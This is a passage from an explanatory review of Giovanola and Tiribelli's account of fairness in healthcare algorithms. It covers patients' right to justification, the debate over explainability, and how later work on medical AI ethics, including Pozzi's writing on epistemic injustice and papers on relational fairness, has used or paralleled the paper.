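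### Whether patients have to ask

Half the people in group B would have attended without help, so belonging to the group is a poor guide to what a particular person needs. Giovanola and Tiribelli deal with this through what they call the "explicitly" clause, which requires that patients ask for extra help.

Their example is an elderly woman who wants to join a health programme that accepts only online applications. She may need help with the form, or she may be good with computers. The system would fail her by ignoring a real need, but also by treating her as vulnerable when she isn't, because that disregards her as a particular person. It should therefore show her what group it has put her in and why, so that she can correct the label and ask for help if she wants it.

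Dropping the exception for needs that the algorithm detects by itself would protect patients' privacy, but some people who need help will never ask for it. They may not know that help is available, or they may distrust the hospital. The elderly woman may be unable to ask if the request form is on the same website.

This can undo the effect of the difference principle. Suppose only twenty of the fifty people in group B who would miss their appointment ask for support, and the hospital offers the remaining slots to group A, where all ten people who need support ask for it. Attendance is then 100% in group A and 70% in group B, the same as under the equal split.

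A better reading of the clause would let the hospital offer help and leave the decision to the patient. The hospital could ask every applicant, by letter or phone as well as online, whether they would like help, and it wouldn't need to profile anyone. Giovanola and Tiribelli come close to this when they suggest semi-structured interviews that can't be used for profiling. Some people still won't respond, and reaching them takes more effort. Baumann worked with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on a proactive outreach system intended to distribute rental assistance more effectively. A hospital that did something similar would have to make predictions about people who hadn't come forward. They would lose some privacy, but they could still decline the help.

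Patients could lose more privacy, because Giovanola and Tiribelli also want researchers to add health problems, including mental illness, to the list of sensitive traits. A patient might welcome help with a form and still not want the hospital's software to label her as mentally ill. Telling her about the label lets her dispute it, but Giovanola and Tiribelli don't say whether she could have it deleted.

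### What patients could demand to know

The right to justification covers the data, the process, the predictions and the decisions. Giovanola and Tiribelli want patients to learn what information went into the algorithm, what correlations led to their profile, and what decisions followed from it. The smoker, for example, would learn that the insurer had recorded her smoking, that the algorithm had linked smoking to high medical bills and classed her as someone who had chosen those bills, and that her premium had risen as a result.

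The smoker wouldn't need the program's code for this. Giovanola and Tiribelli say that full transparency is often unnecessary for an adequate explanation, and they want designers to make algorithms intelligible without infringing the company's intellectual property. With the shorter account, she might show that she quit smoking years ago, or object to the assumption that she chose her illness.

Giovanola and Tiribelli argue that, at present, the people who design and use an algorithm know how it treats patients and can change it, while the patients can do neither. Explanations would reduce this asymmetry of power by letting patients contest decisions and ask for changes. But knowing the reasons for a decision gives a patient only part of that power, since she still can't change the decision if the insurer can ignore her objection.

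Giovanola and Tiribelli also think explanations would help patients resist epistemic injustice, which is wronging someone in their capacity as a knower. The term comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who described two forms in 2007. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone too little credibility because of prejudice, as when a doctor doubts a patient's account of her pain because of her race. In hermeneutical injustice, a group lacks the shared concepts it needs to understand and express an important part of its experience. Giovanola and Tiribelli are mainly concerned that patients whom an algorithm treats unfairly have no part in shaping it, even though such algorithms increasingly affect people's health.

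An explanation is a better remedy for the second form than for the first. A patient who has never heard of risk profiles may know only that the hospital keeps turning her away, and an explanation would give her words for what has happened. But it wouldn't make a prejudiced doctor believe her. Someone would still have to take her evidence seriously and be able to overrule the algorithm.

### Duties and a prohibition

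Designers are responsible for most of the work of making algorithms intelligible. Policymakers have to decide when an algorithm is the best option in a sector as important as healthcare, and support patients who contest a result. They also have to prohibit an algorithm when "a person's request for justification cannot be fulfilled".

The prohibition is the paper's most demanding recommendation, but Tiribelli leaves it out of a 2023 summary written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In the summary, patients instead have a right to social support when nobody fulfils their request for a justification. A company with an algorithm that nobody can explain would have to stop using it under the paper's proposal, but under the summary it could continue as long as patients got help with their complaints.

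How much the prohibition would rule out depends on what counts as a justification. Most algorithms could pass if a list of inputs and general correlations is enough, but many neural networks would fail if patients must learn what produced their own result, because even the developers often can't say.

### The dispute over explanations

The case for demanding explanations is strongest when resources are scarce. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, discuss liver transplants. Most countries give priority to the patients at greatest risk of dying while they wait, and a common score calculates that risk from three blood measurements. Britain's system uses 28 variables about the donor and the recipient, but doctors can still work out how much each one counts. Neural networks promise more accurate matches, but doctors can't work out how much weight they give each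 variable. Even if developers leave out ethnicity and place of residence, a network may pick them up indirectly from other clinical data. A patient who is passed over may die, and nobody could tell her whether such a factor had counted against her.

Rueda and colleagues conclude that a fair procedure requires explainability in such cases, but they don't call for a ban. If three livers are available for no more than three compatible patients, accuracy may matter more, since every patient can get one. They also cite research in which people who had to choose between accuracy and explanations tended to prefer accuracy for the allocation of scarce treatments. This is awkward for Giovanola and Tiribelli's prohibition, because some of the patients it is meant to protect might prefer the more accurate algorithm.

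Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus. They pair each argument with a rebuttal from the literature. One rebuttal to the claim that justice requires explanations is that patients have traditionally had a right to know a technology's benefits and risks but not how it works. Another is that justice in healthcare requires good reasons for decisions and a chance to challenge them, which doctors can often provide without understanding the tool. Opponents of mandatory explanations also point out that doctors prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works. Supporters reply that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient led her to choose it.

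Blackman and Veerapen conclude that explainability isn't necessary if a human makes the decision, because the patient can still question that person. They find the arguments from justice and fundamental rights convincing against unexplainable algorithms that decide on their own. Their position therefore depends on the human actually making the decision. They cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones, and use it to argue that explanations won't help doctors catch errors. But that difficulty also makes the doctor a weaker safeguard. If the doctor's only reason is that the program ranked someone else higher, the patient has nothing to contest.

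Some philosophers think we should ask for an algorithm's decisions to be justifiable, rather than for an explanation of how it works. A decision is justifiable if someone can show the patient why it is correct, using the medical evidence and her own priorities. A patient who learns that her postcode moved her down a waiting list knows how the algorithm reached its result, but not whether the result was right. A second program could draft the justification for her doctor to check, and its argument wouldn't have to match the first program's calculations. A plausible argument could hide a biased decision, so defenders of this view say auditors should compare the stated reasons across many patients to see whether the hospital applies the same standards to everyone.

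This is closer to Forst's idea of justification than the information Giovanola and Tiribelli want patients to have. Telling the smoker that smokers cost more explains her premium, but it doesn't show that charging her more is fair. But Giovanola and Tiribelli are right to ask about the process too. If an insurer's algorithm sets premiums that no employee reviews, and another program writes the justification afterwards, nobody acted on the reasons it gives.

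As of December 2026, patients in the EU can use the General Data Protection Regulation to ask how an algorithm used their data to reach a significant decision made without human involvement. Blackman and Veerapen found this right in dispute, but the EU's Court of Justice confirmed it in February 2025. The AI Act also contains a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that price health insurance but generally not those in medical devices. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the requirements for such stand-alone systems don't apply until 2 December 2027.

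## How has medical AI ethics used the paper?

OpenAlex, a free index of academic publications, had recorded 156 citations of Giovanola and Tiribelli's paper by April 2026, 55 of them from 2025. Interest in the paper has lasted, but citation counts don't distinguish authors who apply its three components from those who only need a reference for the claim that fairness matters.

The clearest use is in a training workbook for British civil servants, which adopts the paper's moral starting point but none of its three components. Several later papers on medical AI make similar arguments about power, respect and being heard, but none of those discussed below cites "Beyond bias and discrimination". They draw on some of the same philosophers, including Rawls, Fricker and Anderson, which is enough to explain the similarity.

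### A workbook for civil servants

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, publishes eight workbooks on using AI responsibly in the public sector. They update and expand the UK government's 2019 guidance. The case studies in the fairness workbook, *AI Fairness in Practice* by Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), come from healthcare.

Leslie and colleagues accept that people disagree about what fairness means, but report considerable agreement that equality and non-discrimination form its core. They first cite Giovanola and Tiribelli when they say that everyone has equal moral worth and so deserves equal respect and concern, both based on the common dignity of every person. Two sentences later they cite the paper again, for the claim that wrongful discrimination occurs when decisions or institutions fail to respect people's equal moral standing. This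 second citation credits Giovanola and Tiribelli with an account of discrimination they took from Eidelson, whom Leslie and colleagues cite in the preceding endnote.

The workbook includes the paper's premise of equal respect but not its conclusion that fairness requires more than ending discrimination. Leslie and colleagues turn equal respect into three practical questions about whether an AI system could lead to harassment, direct discrimination or indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, such as a requirement in a job advert that applicants be native English speakers.

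Leslie and colleagues describe fairness as a duty to treat others as moral equals and to secure everyone's place in a "moral community", which is close to the socio-relational dimension. Only one of the six kinds of fairness they cover concerns statistical metrics, while others concern how staff use a model and the wider society around it.

But an official who asked the three questions could miss the smoker. The UK's Equality Act 2010 protects characteristics such as age, disability, race and sex, but not smoking or poverty. An official who looked only for harm to the groups it protects would notice her case only if smoking were also more common in one of them. The workbook also quotes the European Convention on Human Rights, whose longer list comes closer to covering her case because it includes social origin and property. Under the difference principle, being among the worst off would be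 enough for her case to count.

The series also covers explainability and accountability in separate workbooks, with case studies from social care and education. This is a sensible way to organise a course, but when a patient can't get a reason for a decision, an official trained on the series may see only a lack of transparency. Giovanola and Tiribelli think the patient has also been treated unfairly.

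### What researchers still measure

Liu and colleagues don't cite the paper in their 2025 scoping review, which defines AI fairness as the absence of AI bias. They searched five databases up to September 2024, found 11,133 papers and kept 467. All 467 used retrospective data, so the review describes researchers' tests, not the ethics literature.

Liu and colleagues' main finding is that the technical work on fairness has little connection to medical practice. More than half of the studies looked at race or ethnicity, and more than half at sex or gender, but far fewer looked at any other attribute except age. Nine medical fields had fewer than five papers each. In oral health, for example, an earlier review had found about 200 studies of AI by 2020, but Liu and colleagues found only one study of its fairness. In 200 of the 467 papers, the researchers looked for bias without trying to reduce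 it, and only 33 papers documented clinician involvement.

The review also complicates Giovanola and Tiribelli's complaint that the field focuses only on distribution. Just 18 studies dealt with how to distribute something among patients or institutions. Even these mainly addressed computing problems, such as how hospitals that train a model together should divide the benefits, rather than problems such as who gets a vaccine. A hospital can learn little about who receives care from the usual comparisons of accuracy, since doctors may ignore the model or have too few beds to act on it.

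Explanations also had a limited role. In 41 studies, researchers used techniques for explaining a model's results, and in 32 of these they were trying to find out how bias arose. This helps the people who build and check the model, but a patient with a right to justification needs an explanation she can use to challenge her own result.

Liu and colleagues' recommendations go further than their definition would suggest. They call for ways to measure procedural fairness, the fairness of how people reach a decision, which they say researchers have largely neglected. They also want patients to be able to understand how an algorithm affects their diagnosis or treatment, which they connect with respect for patients' autonomy. They want more work on fairness to individuals too, but warn that using more personal details puts privacy at risk. Giovanola and Tiribelli's requirement to respect particular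 individuals raises the same privacy problem.

One of their examples supports keeping sex in the data. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, a score that helps decide who gets a liver transplant, relies partly on creatinine, a substance in the blood that indicates kidney function. Women typically have less creatinine than men, so applying one standard to both makes women's kidneys look healthier than they are and lowers their chance of a transplant. Because the problem comes from ignoring sex, deleting sex from the formula couldn't fix it.

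### Whether anyone believes the patient

Giovanola and Tiribelli mention epistemic injustice mainly as something that explanations could help patients resist. Giorgia Pozzi, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has studied it in its own right. Pozzi's *Dimensions of Algorithmic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (2025) takes up Hull's (2023) complaint that critics concerned with fairness often focus too much on the technology and too little on the social conditions in which it operates.

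Pozzi's main example is NarxCare, a program that flags possible misuse of prescription drugs. Pain is hard to verify, so patients' accounts of it are important evidence. If a doctor trusts the program's score over the patient's account without good reason, the patient may suffer testimonial injustice. She says such injustices often accompany bias and discrimination but are not reducible to them.

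NarxCare gives Giovanola and Tiribelli a better example than the care-management score, where the fault was a badly chosen label. Even if NarxCare were equally accurate for every group, doctors could still stop listening to patients after seeing the score, and comparing error rates would not reveal it. One could blame the doctors for this, but Pozzi also blames how much power over decisions people give these systems, which a hospital can change without changing the software.

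Her remedies are therefore mostly for clinicians and their workplaces, whereas Giovanola and Tiribelli assign most of the work to designers and policymakers. Doctors could reach their own conclusions alongside the system instead of only checking its output. Medical schools could teach students to question their own authority, and developers could stop making vague claims that AI outperforms doctors.

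*Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) connects the same concern to who controls a medical system. It uses an account of control with two conditions. First, the whole arrangement, including staff and rules as well as software, must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Second, at least one person involved must understand what the technology can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. The first condition fails if nobody takes patients' reasons seriously enough for them to have any effect.

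The right to justification is mainly about the reasons a hospital gives a patient. If a doctor refuses a woman a painkiller because of her score, a justification would tell her why. The first condition is about the reasons a patient gives the hospital, so the woman's own account of her illness must also be able to change the result. The condition doesn't settle who should prevail if the patient wants relief and the doctor fears addiction.

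Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also warn that inviting patients to take part is not enough, because a developer can collect their views and then ignore them. Superficial participation can even become a subtle form of exploitation. They add that clinicians, despite their training, can also lose their standing if a hospital expects them to defer to a program. A doctor under pressure to follow a score isn't clearly on either side of the imbalance of power that Giovanola and Tiribelli describe.

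### Relationships and categories

Outside medicine, *Beyond Distributions*, by Wegner, Decker and Leicht-Scholten, describes a review of research on algorithms and relational justice, which is about power and how people and institutions treat one another. It is a short abstract presented at a European workshop in July 2024. Giovanola and Tiribelli's paper seems to belong in such a review, but it is not among the abstract's 31 references. The omission may mean very little, because the results were preliminary.

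Wegner and colleagues report in their abstract that many authors object to how fairness research sorts people into fixed categories. Gender identity can be fluid, for instance, but a dataset usually offers only a few options, and the wrong one can misrepresent or stigmatise someone. This is a difficulty for Giovanola and Tiribelli because their decisional nodes depend on such categories. The system has to class a woman as elderly before it can ask whether she needs help with a form. Letting her see and correct the label helps if she has been put in the wrong category, but it helps less if none of the available categories fits.

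Wegner and colleagues also explain that relational egalitarians see unfair distribution as a symptom of unequal relationships, and so want to address the relationships first. Giovanola and Tiribelli treat the distributive and relational dimensions as complementary. The difference could matter to a hospital with a limited budget, which might have to choose between more support slots and a better complaints process. The abstract gives no guidance on such choices, and its authors acknowledge that it is hard to turn a relational view into concrete advice.

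### Recognition in recent medical papers

General reviews of medical AI now use the vocabulary of recognition. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, distinguish three kinds of fairness. Distributive fairness concerns who benefits, procedural fairness concerns whether diverse people take a meaningful part in development, and recognition fairness concerns whether systems respect human dignity and take account of the social causes of illness. They cite Rawls for the first and Fraser for the last. Their scheme is quite close to Giovanola and Tiribelli's, but they give it only a few sentences. For detecting bias, they still recommend comparing a model's performance across groups.

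Ahmad (2025) develops the idea in more detail in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*. An AI surrogate would predict what an unconscious patient would have wanted, for example whether she would have refused resuscitation. Hospitals don't yet use such systems. Human surrogates, even close relatives, rarely guess a patient's wishes correctly more than 68% of the time.

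In the United States, Black patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of mistrust and partly because of different preferences. A surrogate that recommended such orders at equal rates would satisfy equal allocation, but it could override some patients' wishes. A mistaken order is also the more serious error, because doctors can reconsider a decision to resuscitate but can't bring back a patient who dies because of the order. Ahmad therefore proposes penalising that mistake more heavily when training the model.

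Ahmad uses "relational fairness" to mean treating patients as people with families and cultures. A system would fail at this if it treated silence as consent or ignored a family's custom of deciding together. Ahmad also proposes temporal fairness, because people change their minds as an illness progresses, and a surrogate trained on old statements may no longer represent the patient's views. Both ideas resemble respect for particular individuals, but the second also covers change over time, which Giovanola and Tiribelli don't discuss.

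The example also shows a gap in their account, which relies on patients to ask for help, demand reasons and correct mistaken labels. An unconscious patient can do none of these, so someone else would have to exercise her right to justification. Ahmad would let relatives and clinicians challenge a recommendation, preferably before an ethics committee, though relatives may misjudge her wishes too.

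The proposal isn't entirely consistent. Ahmad argues that equal rates can be the wrong goal, but then lists a gap of less than 5% between groups as a possible audit check. The check makes sense if a larger gap prompts an investigation, but not if developers have to remove the gap.

For *Beyond the algorithm*, a study of cancer imaging, Cano Abadía and Goisauf (2026) reviewed the literature and interviewed thirteen people, including developers, clinicians and patient representatives. They use "relational" to describe trustworthiness, which they conclude develops as people work with a system and with one another. Their discussion of fairness is more conventional, covering transparent procedures and the distribution of access and results.

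Their interviews are still relevant to the right to justification. The professionals mostly wanted to know what criteria a model used, rather than its inner workings, so that they could explain a result to a patient or notice a mistake. This supports Giovanola and Tiribelli's view that an adequate explanation often doesn't require full transparency, although thirteen interviews, many of them within one research project, are modest evidence. Even information about a model's criteria may be hard to get. Cano Abadía and Goisauf cite a study of radiology products approved for sale in Europe, whose makers often published very little about training data, ethical considerations or limitations.

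### Criticism and tests

Nobody appears to have published an article devoted to criticizing Giovanola and Tiribelli's argument, or to have built or tested a system based on their framework. At least one of the 156 works that cite the paper could easily contain a critical paragraph.

Tests are lacking partly because old hospital records can be used to test only some of the paper's account of fairness. Researchers could use them to check which of two models leaves the worst-off group better off, which would test part of the distributive dimension. But they couldn't learn from the records whether a patient who asked for a reason would have received a good one, or whether her objection would have changed anything. For that, a hospital would have to give real patients explanations and a way to appeal, and then count how many decisions changed.
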